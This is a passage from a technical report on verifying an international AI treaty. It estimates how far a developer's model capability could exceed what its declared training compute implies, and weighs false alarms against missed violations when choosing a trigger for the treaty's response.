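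There is evidence that such margins can shrink quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small project that matches GPT-2 at a 600th of the training cost, though cheaper chips also lower cost. *The Closing Window* considers a future in which a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The argument also covers only training runs that start from scratch. If a developer started with someone else's weights or wrote knowledge directly into the program, most of the learning would have happened elsewhere.

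An inspector can reasonably ignore a run of 10^18 FLOP from scratch. For now, they can probably ignore one of 10^22 FLOP too, if they recheck that judgement as methods improve. The developer that declared 10^25 FLOP needs an efficiency gain of only 160×, which is a little over two years of progress at 10× a year. No known limit on learning rules out a gain of that size.

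## Combining the uncertainties into a safety margin

No known law limits how efficient a rival's training could be, so an inspector can only give a capability level that the rival's model stays under with a stated probability. The inspector multiplies the declared compute by a safety margin and reads the capability level for that result off the calibration curve. For the developer that declared 10^25 FLOP, with a curve six months old, published figures give a margin of about 42 for 95% probability and about 125 for 99%, compared with a central factor of 3.2. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the developer has no hidden lead beyond the differences visible among published models.

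### The calculation in powers of ten

Efficiency factors multiply, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, which add. A factor of 10 counts as 1, a factor of 100 as 2 and a factor of 3.2 as 0.5. The simplest way to represent the uncertainty is a bell curve, or normal distribution, over these logarithms, with its width given by the standard deviation. 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, 95% lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above it, and 99% lie below the point 2.326 above it.

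The inspector is unsure how much methods have improved since the curve's date. Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. In powers of ten the centre is 1 and the interval runs from 0.30 to 1.70:

standard deviation over a year = (1.70 − 0.30) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.545

Over six months both numbers halve, to a centre of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.273. (Halving the standard deviation assumes that progress is steady and only its rate is unknown. If progress came in independent random bursts, the figure would be 0.386, and the 95% margin would be 52 instead of 42.)

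The inspector is also unsure how the rival's model compares with a typical one. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so

standard deviation between models = 1.61 / (2 × 1.28) = 0.629

The centre here is zero, because the inspector has no reason yet to think the rival better or worse than typical. If the two uncertainties are independent, their squares add:

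combined standard deviation = √(0.273² + 0.629²) = 0.686

95% margin = 10^(0.5 + 1.645 × 0.686) = 10^1.628 ≈ 42

99% margin = 10^(0.5 + 2.326 × 0.686) = 10^2.096 ≈ 125

The developer's effective compute is therefore below 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP with 95% probability and below about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP with 99%.

Differences between models account for 84% of the combined variance. If the inspector knew the field's rate of progress exactly, the 95% margin would fall only to 34. By contrast, when Tadepalli studied whether AI research could accelerate on its own, he found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined. The rate matters less here because the curve is only six months old. With a year-old curve, the 95% margin is 234.

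It would also be 234 if the yearly rate, in powers of ten, had doubled just after the inspector fitted the curve. The inspector might not notice in time. In simulations with moderate noise, the method of Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but it also produced a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories that had no acceleration.

### Multiplying the separate worst cases

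A more cautious inspector might multiply the 95% worst cases for the two uncertainties. There is a 95% chance that methods have improved by a factor of less than 8.9 since the curve's date, and the same chance that the rival's model is less than 10.8 times as efficient as a typical one. The product is a margin of 96, more than twice the 42 from the combined calculation.

If the two uncertainties are independent, 96 is too high for a 95% bound. Both are unlikely to be near their worst cases at once, so the developer would exceed 96 only about 1.5% of the time. The overestimate grows with the number of uncertainties. With five equal and independent uncertainties, a rival would exceed the product of the five 95% worst cases about once in 8,500 times.

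Toxicologists have long had the same argument about safety margins. To set a safe human dose from animal experiments, regulators commonly take a dose that did no observable harm and divide it by a generic factor of 100. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, object that the risk remaining at the resulting limit is unknown. They propose setting a dose that protects a stated share of people from an effect of a stated size, with a stated level of confidence.

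*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* recounts the complaint that multiplying worst cases is too cautious, but also finds weaknesses in the probabilistic alternative, which needs an accurate distribution for every factor and some knowledge of how the factors are correlated. Toxicologists usually assume that the factors are independent, and different choices of distribution can lead to different conclusions. An inspector who prefers 42 to 96 relies on the same kind of assumptions.

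In their European Food Safety Authority paper, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) accept cautious assumptions but want assessors to quantify how much uncertainty those assumptions cover. By that standard, the inspector could use 96 if they call it a 98.5% bound and state that it assumes independence.

### When the larger margin is justified

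The two uncertainties may have a common cause. If methods have been improving unusually fast, the gap between developers that have adopted the latest methods and those that haven't may be unusually wide. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin rises from 42 to 66. With perfect correlation, both worst cases occur together and the margin is exactly 96.

An inspector who monitors many developers has another reason to use 96. The field's rate of progress is the same for all of them, so an inspector who underestimates it will set every bound too low. Chiu and Slob distinguish between the share of people protected and the confidence in the estimate. Applying that distinction here, the inspector can be 95% confident that a margin of 96 will cover 95% of developers' models, whereas a margin of 42 has a 95% probability of covering a single developer chosen without regard to its efficiency.

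A rival may also choose its method deliberately. Suppose it tries fourteen training recipes in small experiments and uses the best for the declared run. If their efficiencies vary as much as those of published models, the best of the fourteen will more likely than not exceed the 95th percentile. The "worst case" of 10.8 is then close to what the inspector should expect. In practice the rival would gain less, because some of the measured spread is noise or tuning to the exam, and the best recipe in small experiments may not be the best at full scale.

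Even 96 is too low for an inspector who knows nothing about how the uncertainties are related. Suppose there is a 1.35% chance that methods have improved by more than 12.7 times, and a 3.65% chance that the rival's model is more than 13.4 times as efficient as a typical one. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 5%, however the two are related, so 12.7 × 13.4, or about 170, is a valid 95% margin. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020) derives bounds of this kind for any number of uncertain quantities, and shows that with two quantities, the best way to split the 5% between them gives the exact worst case.

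The worst case gives a higher margin than perfect correlation because it pairs the extreme values differently. Perfect correlation pairs the most extreme values with each other, which produces a few enormous totals but leaves the 95th percentile at 96. If each extreme value is instead paired with one that is only moderately high, more of the totals are large, and all of the worst 5% of cases can be 170 or above. It is hard to think of a reason why AI methods would follow that pattern. The figure of 170 is mainly useful as an upper limit, because no correlation between the two uncertainties can push the margin above it while their separate distributions stay the same.

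### From margins to scores

In the data of Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on a broad exam by 0.789. For a model that the inspector expected to score 50% before any correction, a margin M gives

log-odds = 0.789 × log₁₀ M

The central factor adds 0.39, which makes the expected score 60%. The 95% margin adds 1.28, for a score of 78%. A second conversion uses the combined capability scale of Ho and colleagues, on which the score rises from the uncorrected 1.55 by 0.168 × ln M.

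| Estimate | Margin | Exam score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 50% | 1.55 |
| Central | 3.2 | 60% | 1.74 |
| 95% bound, independent | 42 | 78% | 2.18 |
| Separate 95% cases multiplied | 96 | 83% | 2.31 |
| 99% bound, independent | 125 | 84% | 2.36 |
| 95% bound, any relationship | 170 | 85% | 2.41 |

The 95% bound is 0.44 above the central estimate on the capability scale. That is about ten months of frontier progress at the rate of 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured. The bound corresponds to a time horizon of about half an hour of a skilled person's work, compared with six minutes for the central estimate. Exam scores flatten out as they approach 100%, so they make the larger margins look more alike than they are.

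The treaty limit of 2.40 corresponds to a margin of about 160. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves, the chance that this developer has exceeded the limit is about 0.6%. Only the last margin in the table would put the 95% bound above the limit.

The slope of 0.789 has a standard error of 0.19, and among the larger models from major developers it was only 0.467. The slope affects both the factor of 41 and the final conversion to an exam score, so any change to it must be applied to both. With a slope of 0.467, the same gap in exam scores is worth about 530 times the compute instead of 41, the margin grows almost fivefold to about 200, and the 95% exam score falls from 78% to 75%. Changing the slope only in the final conversion would wrongly lower the score to 68%. Because the score changes much less than the margin, an inspector whose treaty limit is itself a score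 should do as much of the calculation as possible in scores.

### Where the inputs can mislead

**The rival's usual efficiency.** The 41-fold gap covers only variation within firms, but an inspector also doesn't know the rival's average efficiency. The averages of the ten large developers have a standard deviation of about 0.46 on a log10 scale, and including this spread raises the 95% margin from 42 to 72. Much of the spread may be estimation error, since the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise. The right margin for an unfamiliar developer is probably between 42 and 72.

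The gap also depends on the subject. In competition mathematics it was 186-fold, which gives a 95% margin of 106. An inspector who used the general exam to bound mathematical ability would set the bound much too low.

Most of the sample of published models came from a public leaderboard of open models, where some 770 entries were built on only 211 base models. When a fine-tuned model had no token count of its own, the researchers used its base model's. For several leading closed models, they relied on outsiders' estimates of size and training data. Errors in these figures look like differences in efficiency, so they tend to make the estimated gap too wide. But the sample also omits secret methods, which could make the gap too narrow.

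**Distillation.** Adding a separate factor for copying a stronger model would count much of the gain twice, because the inputs already reflect ordinary copying. Mertens and colleagues, for example, list teacher models among the advantages that their developer averages capture. An inspector who suspects the rival of such copying might multiply the margin by a further five, which would raise it from 42 to 212 and the capability bound to 2.45, over the treaty limit.

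Ho and colleagues removed distilled models before estimating 6× a year, so an inspector who uses their rate has a better case for adding a factor for distillation. The 10× in the worked case is a judgement informed by studies that treated distillation differently, so the extra factor should cover only this rival's copying beyond what is usual, for example from an unusually strong teacher.

**The published range for the rate.** Experts often make intervals like Ho's too narrow. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave ranges that they were 75% sure contained the answers to four questions. Well-calibrated ranges would contain three of the four answers on average, but the median expert's contained two. If Ho's interval had only a 50% chance of containing the true rate, the 95% margin would be 69. Replacing his estimate and interval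 with those from Scher's MIRI forecast gives 74. At the other extreme, Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year gives 14.

Large measurement errors are far more common than a bell curve predicts. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields to see how often they disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. If errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard uncertainties less than once in a million pairs. In comparisons between laboratories, where nobody knew the expected answer in advance, 12% of pairs differed by that much. Some errors came from causes that no one had thought of. Physicists at the LEP particle collider worked for five years before they found that stray current from nearby electric trains was disturbing the magnetic field.

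Bailey found that the disagreements fitted Student's t-distribution, a curve with much fatter tails, with about two or three degrees of freedom. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails.) The inspector can keep the same centre and the same 80% range and change only the shape:

| Shape | 95% margin | 99% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 42 | 125 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 58 | 860 |
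| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 73 | 5,600 |

The 95% margin rises by less than a factor of two, while the 99% margin rises by a factor of 45. Bailey's curve describes repeated measurements of one quantity rather than differences between AI models, so it may not be the right one here. But with only 122 models from the ten large developers in the data, an inspector has very little evidence about the most efficient 1%, so a 99% bound mostly reflects the shape of the curve they chose.

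### A small chance of a large hidden lead

None of these corrections covers a rival that has made an important discovery and kept it secret. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer has a further 100-fold advantage, equal to two years of undisclosed progress at 10× a year. The chance that it exceeds a margin M is now

0.95 × (chance of exceeding M without the lead) + 0.05 × (chance of exceeding M/100 without the lead)

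At the old 95% margin of 42, this comes to about 9%, so the bound fails nearly twice as often as the inspector intended. To restore the stated probabilities, they have to find the values of M at which the expression equals 5% and 1%:

| Chance of a further 100-fold lead | 95% margin | 99% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 125 |
| 1% | 49 | 210 |
| 5% | 107 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 335 | 2,400 |

Including a 5% chance of the lead raises the 95% bound on the capability scale from 2.18 to 2.33, still under the treaty limit, and the 99% bound from 2.36 to 2.74, above GPT-5. The chance that the developer has broken the limit rises from 0.6% to about 4%, nearly all of it due to the possible lead. The central estimate hardly moves, so an inspector who looked only at that would see no reason for concern.

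Neither the 5% nor the 100 was measured. If the inspector can't limit the size of the lead, they have to count every case with a lead as a failure of the bound, and fit the remaining risk into what is left of the 5% failure rate that a 95% bound allows. A 2% chance of an unlimited lead then requires a margin of 61, and a 4% chance requires 122. At 5% or more, no finite margin gives a 95% bound.

Benford and colleagues accept that assessors can't include unknown unknowns in a probability. They recommend reporting the result as conditional on whatever the assessors could not quantify. For this developer, the inspector could report a 95% probability that capability is below 2.18, provided the developer has no large hidden lead. Whoever uses that figure still has to judge how likely such a lead is.

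## Predicting specific dangerous capabilities when efficiency is known

Suppose the inspector somehow learned the rival's efficiency factor exactly. For the developer that declared 10^25 FLOP, most of the safety margin would disappear. With a factor of 3.2, its general capability score is 1.74. But a treaty is more likely to restrict particular abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Getting from compute to any of these takes several predictions in a row:

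compute → training loss → benchmark score → real task → harm

### From compute to a benchmark score

The first link is the most reliable, because loss follows compute closely when the training method stays the same. But loss depends on the text used to measure it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two public collections of text. At a given loss, one collection gave better scores on a question-answering test when they measured loss on web pages, and the other did when they measured it on computer code.

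The second link is much weaker. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Some of this came from the design of the tests. A set of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one project and a smooth one in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do.

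Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving out loss. They trained 130 models and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(accuracy) = A / compute^α

Here A and α are constants for each benchmark. Using runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, they predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school-level mathematics. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of both steps.

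An inspector can't expect the same precision. All 130 models came from one team using similar methods, and the largest was trained with about 1/250 of the compute in the worked case. When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing, so it can't be used to predict an ability that hasn't begun to appear. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a learned predictor that beat a standard scaling-law method by 44% on average over 66 tasks, but it needs detailed losses and test scores from the training run, which a compute declaration doesn't include.

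*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to the inspector's. It fitted curves to earlier models from a set of 38 and predicted the scores of later ones on six benchmarks. The typical error was 10.2 percentage points when predicting from compute, and 6.8 when predicting from a general capability score calculated from the other five benchmarks. So an inspector who knew a rival's general ability exactly would still be about 7 points out on a typical benchmark, and would need to add about 11 points to the prediction for a 95% upper bound. The error for a dangerous skill is probably larger, because each benchmark in the study was an ordinary test much like the five behind the general score.

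### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models below a certain size score no better than chance, while larger ones do well. If dangerous abilities behave like this, results from small models give no warning. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the task.

A 32-step task that counts as a success only if every step is right illustrates their argument. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 1,300 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the task score.

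Later work supports both sides. Lourie and colleagues note that using a different measure sometimes removes the jump, but that some abilities remain "stubbornly emergent". Other researchers have linked sudden improvements to the model's loss falling below a threshold.

Whether the scoring causes the jump hardly matters for a treaty, because many dangerous tasks really are all-or-nothing. An attacker who needs 32 steps to take over a network hasn't done it after 25. Still, the reply suggests a better way to watch for dangerous capabilities by measuring success on the individual steps in models whose effective compute is known.

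A jump of this kind happened recently in cybersecurity. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on its long-task benchmark at the end of 2025. A few months later, leading models began to solve some of it. An inspector trying to predict this change from the 2025 scores would have had only zeros to extrapolate from.

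### From exams to long tasks

The length of task that a model can complete is closer to what a treaty is meant to limit, and it correlates fairly well with compute. Within the two model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, compute explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, after controlling for fixed differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for the balance between model size and data raised this to 95%. They had only 30 data points, and they estimated some of the task lengths from exam scores instead of measuring them.

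A general score also predicts task length better than most individual benchmarks do. The combined score of Ho and colleagues explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was one of the worst predictors, even though the tasks being predicted were mostly software tasks.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which implies that yearly growth rose from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. The Decoder's *AI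 offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months, and AISI puts the doubling time for general software tasks at 4.2 months.

These trends reflect both larger training runs and better methods, so an inspector can't use them to work out how much compute a cyber skill requires. They do show how quickly a calibration curve for cyber would go out of date. AISI is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure further progress. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them.

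The result also depends on test conditions. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, but in its simulated networks performance was probably still rising at 100 million tokens. Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet using simple supporting software, while the best public setup for the same model got 62%. The declared training compute would be the same in both cases.

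### From a completed task to harm

Even a perfect forecast of what a model can do wouldn't say how much damage it would cause. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend comparing a model with a base case. One simple way to write the comparison is

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

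Compute helps predict only one of these quantities, the success rate with the model. The others depend on how many people want to attack, what they could already do and how well their targets are defended. If attackers usually fail at a step where the model can't help, a much better model adds little harm. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes often span a very broad range. A treaty can avoid estimating harm by setting its limit in terms of a task, such as taking over a test network without human help.

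### Efficiency in one domain

Knowing a rival's general efficiency doesn't reveal its efficiency at a particular skill. If E is the general factor, the factor for one domain is

E_domain = E × S

where S is the extra advantage, or disadvantage, in that domain. The inspector now knows E but not S.

Mathematics shows how much S can vary. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the efficiency gap between models was 186-fold on hard mathematics and 41-fold on general questions. Shared progress was also faster on hard mathematics (11-fold against 7.5-fold). Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

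Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between subjects. They estimate that, between the start and end of their data, the score near the top of the range for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on a broad knowledge exam. They also reduced the benchmark results to three underlying factors that explained about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute. Compute therefore predicts a model's overall level much better than its particular strengths.

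A developer can create such strengths deliberately. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company turned its base model into separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding. It trained each one on high-quality examples from its area, then used reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

A rival could use the same method to make a separate model that specializes in breaking into computers. The fine-tuning cases described earlier suggest this might add only a few percent to total compute. It would also hardly change a general score, because a gain of 30 points on one benchmark out of 38 raises a plain average by 0.8 points.

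The figures for mathematics give a rough idea of the extra margin needed. In powers of ten, a 186-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.89. If the rival's general efficiency is typical, and general efficiency has a correlation of ρ with efficiency in the domain, the remaining standard deviation is 0.89 × √(1 − ρ²). No one has published ρ, so the table uses several values.

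| Correlation, ρ | Extra 95% margin for the domain | Total margin, with a known general factor of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 58 |
| 0 | 29 | 91 |

The total margin for mathematics was 106 when the inspector also had to estimate general efficiency. With a correlation of 0.5, knowing that efficiency exactly cuts the margin by only about half.

### AI research

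A bound on general ability applies best to the engineering side of AI research, such as writing training code and running experiments, because the combined score predicts the length of software tasks well. An extra margin of about 4 seems reasonable for this kind of work. In the worked example, this margin raises the equivalent score from 1.74 to 1.99 and the task length from 6 minutes to about 16.

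This margin is a judgement based on related skills, because no good public curve links compute directly to research ability. Pimpale and colleagues had to use release dates to forecast scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, because the developers of most leading models no longer disclose their compute.

A model's ability to invent new methods is harder to predict. Two of the strongest general models of the time got very different results in Epoch AI's SDPO experiment. One task can't establish how general ability relates to inventiveness, but the gap is a reason not to apply the margin of 4 to invention. An error here would also matter more than elsewhere, because a model that finds better training methods changes the rival's efficiency factor, and the figure the inspector is assumed to know would soon be wrong.

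### Cyberattacks

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's declared figures nearly match the worked case, so it allows an unusually direct check. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put its overall ability about eight months behind the leading American models, or roughly at the level of GPT-5. That is far above the 1.74 in the worked case, whose curve reflects models from 2024. The useful comparison is between the model's general and cyber abilities.

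AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. That puts V4-Pro's cyber skills about three months ahead of its general level. At the pace of frontier progress that Ho and colleagues measured, three months is equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute. But in a simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was released.

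GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, had a smaller gap between its cyber ability and its general ability. CAISI compared its general ability to that of a model from December 2025 and its cyber ability to that of one from February 2026. This two-month difference corresponds to about 1.7 times the compute. These conversions are rough, especially for V4-Pro, because its general and cyber results come from different agencies using different tests.

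Kimi K3 ranked just below the best American models on a general index, but CAISI (2026), testing jointly with AISI, found it far behind them at attacking software. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness with the claim that K3 learned by distillation, though the cyber results alone can't establish that.

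K3 also completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, so the result doesn't show how K3 would do against a well-defended company.

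An extra margin of 4 would cover the leads that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 showed. Neither result shows what a developer could do if it were trying to build a cyber weapon, so an inspector should use a margin closer to 18 for a rival with that motive. In the worked case, this raises the equivalent score to 2.23 and the task length to about 38 minutes. AISI's experience suggests revising the margin often, since a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had solved before.

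### Biological weapons

The bound holds reasonably well for written knowledge of biology. The curves of Zhang and colleagues still held for later models on tasks including GPQA's science questions. Results from DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash model also support this. It took about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute and achieved comparable results on reasoning when given more time, but it had less factual knowledge. For this kind of knowledge, an extra margin of 4 is a fair starting point.

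Helping someone through practical laboratory work is a different skill, and the evidence linking it to compute is thin. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes studies of more than 30 leading systems in areas that include biology and chemistry, but the results can't produce a calibration curve without the compute used to train each system. A rival could also train on specialised laboratory data. Until better evidence exists, an inspector could use the cyber margin of 18, though no evidence specific to biology supports that number.

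No multiple of the general margin works for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, rather than text. These models can help design biological molecules but may be unable to answer any exam questions. The calibration curve would treat a run of 10^23 FLOP as a language model that scores about 0.97 and can complete tasks that take a person about 22 seconds, but these estimates are meaningless for a model that doesn't read English.

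President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The thousandfold difference was a policy choice, not a measured efficiency factor. A treaty that covers biological design would similarly need a separate declaration for biological models, with a calibration curve based on biological tasks.

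## False alarms and missed violations under each kind of estimate

An inspector with both a central estimate and a 95% bound still has to choose which one triggers the treaty's response. Suppose the two states agree on a capability limit of 10^27 effective FLOP. On the calibration curve used so far, this is a score of about 2.32, slightly stricter than the limit of 2.40 in earlier examples. A trigger based on the central estimate misses most violations, but with one based on the bound, most responses target developers that have complied. Which problem is worse depends on the response and how much harm a violation could do.

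### Two triggers for one limit

For a curve six months old, the margin calculation gave a central factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2, and a 95% margin of 10^1.628, or 42. Dividing the limit by each gives the triggers:

central trigger = 10^27 / 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

bound trigger = 10^27 / 10^1.628 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The bound trigger is about 13 times lower. Now take a developer that declares 10^26 FLOP, between the two. It has broken the limit only if its efficiency factor is above 10, which counts as 1 in powers of ten. The distribution has its centre at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.686, so the limit lies

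(1 − 0.5) / 0.686 = 0.73 standard deviations above the centre

and 23% of a bell curve is beyond that point. Under the bound trigger, the inspector responds to a developer that has probably complied. Under the central trigger, the inspector does nothing about a chance of nearly one in four.

| Declared compute (FLOP) | Chance of being over the limit | Central trigger | Bound trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
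| 10^25 | 1.4% | No response | No response |
| 2.4 × 10^25 | 5% | No response | Borderline |
| 10^26 | 23% | No response | Response |
| 3.2 × 10^26 | 50% | Borderline | Response |
| 10^27 | 77% | Response | Response |

The developer in the worked case declared 10^25 FLOP and gets no response under either trigger. But these chances leave out the possibility of a hidden lead. If we include the 5% chance of a further 100-fold advantage used earlier, the developer's chance of being over the limit rises to 5.2%. The bound trigger then falls to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the declared compute, so the developer would get a response under that trigger.

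*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. A reply points out that this covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. A central trigger of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP would pass every model at or below 10^26, although GPT-5 had already exceeded a score of 2.32 in 2025. Much of the error comes from the example's outdated curve. Refitting it after two years of progress at 10× a year would make both triggers 100 times lower.

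### What a false alarm and a miss are worth

The choice between the triggers comes down to a standard decision rule, which O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies to a government deciding whether to accuse a treaty partner. There are four possible outcomes, because the partner has either violated or complied and the government either responds or doesn't. If p is the probability of a violation, responding is better when

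p × (value of responding to a violation) + (1 − p) × (value of responding to compliance)

is greater than

p × (value of ignoring a violation) + (1 − p) × (value of leaving a compliant partner alone)

Call the difference between the two violation outcomes the cost of a miss, and the difference between the two compliance outcomes the cost of a false alarm. Then the rule becomes

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

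or, after rearranging,

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the inspector should respond when p is above 50%, which is the central trigger. So an inspector who uses the central trigger because it seems neutral is assuming that missing a violation is no worse than responding to a compliant developer. Responding to the developer at 23% makes sense only if a miss is at least 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At the bound trigger, where p is 5%, a miss has to be at least 19 times as bad.

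This ratio depends heavily on people's views about AI risk. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million in delay, and the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Suppose also that responding to a violation would prevent the catastrophe. The cost of a miss then depends on how likely a system above the limit is to cause it.

| Chance that a missed violation causes the catastrophe | Cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm | Respond when p is above | Trigger (declared FLOP) |
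|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 8.0 × 10^24 |

Two people who agree on every technical fact about compute could therefore want triggers 40 times apart, and more data on efficiency wouldn't settle their disagreement. The lowest trigger is also the least reliable. With the fatter-tailed curve that gave a 99% margin of 860, that trigger would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

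EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the former Trump adviser's objection that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers and give better-funded competitors an edge. Sacks put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, 100 times higher. If he is right, the cutoff would cover many developers that are well behind the leaders. However, the Anthropic figure suggests that some leading models are much closer to the cutoff than Sacks assumed.

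Governments disagreed in this way in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not from seismology. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

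### Many declarations at once

A single calculation understates how often false alarms and missed violations would happen. Epoch AI has identified 33 models, publicly disclosed up to mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it gives a compute figure for 25 of them. Thirteen of those 25 are above the bound trigger, but only one, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the central trigger.

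Suppose an inspector received those 25 figures as new declarations and knew nothing else about the developers. Adding up their chances of being over the limit gives an expected 2.3 violations. With the bound trigger, the inspector would respond to 13 developers, about 11 of them compliant, and miss an average of 0.3 violations. With the central trigger, they would respond to one developer and miss 1.7. Moving from the central trigger to the bound trigger therefore costs about 7.6 extra false alarms for each extra violation caught. (These totals are only illustrative. Many of the compute figures are estimates from benchmark scores, a method that is typically off by a factor of 2.2.)

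The number of declarations is also growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that the total number of released models above 10^25 FLOP would rise from 77 at the end of 2026 to 165 at the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for the later date. Above 10^26 FLOP, their median forecast rises from 24 to 81. Epoch AI (2025), in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable, publicly known models, so a treaty inspector would probably receive more declarations than they predict.

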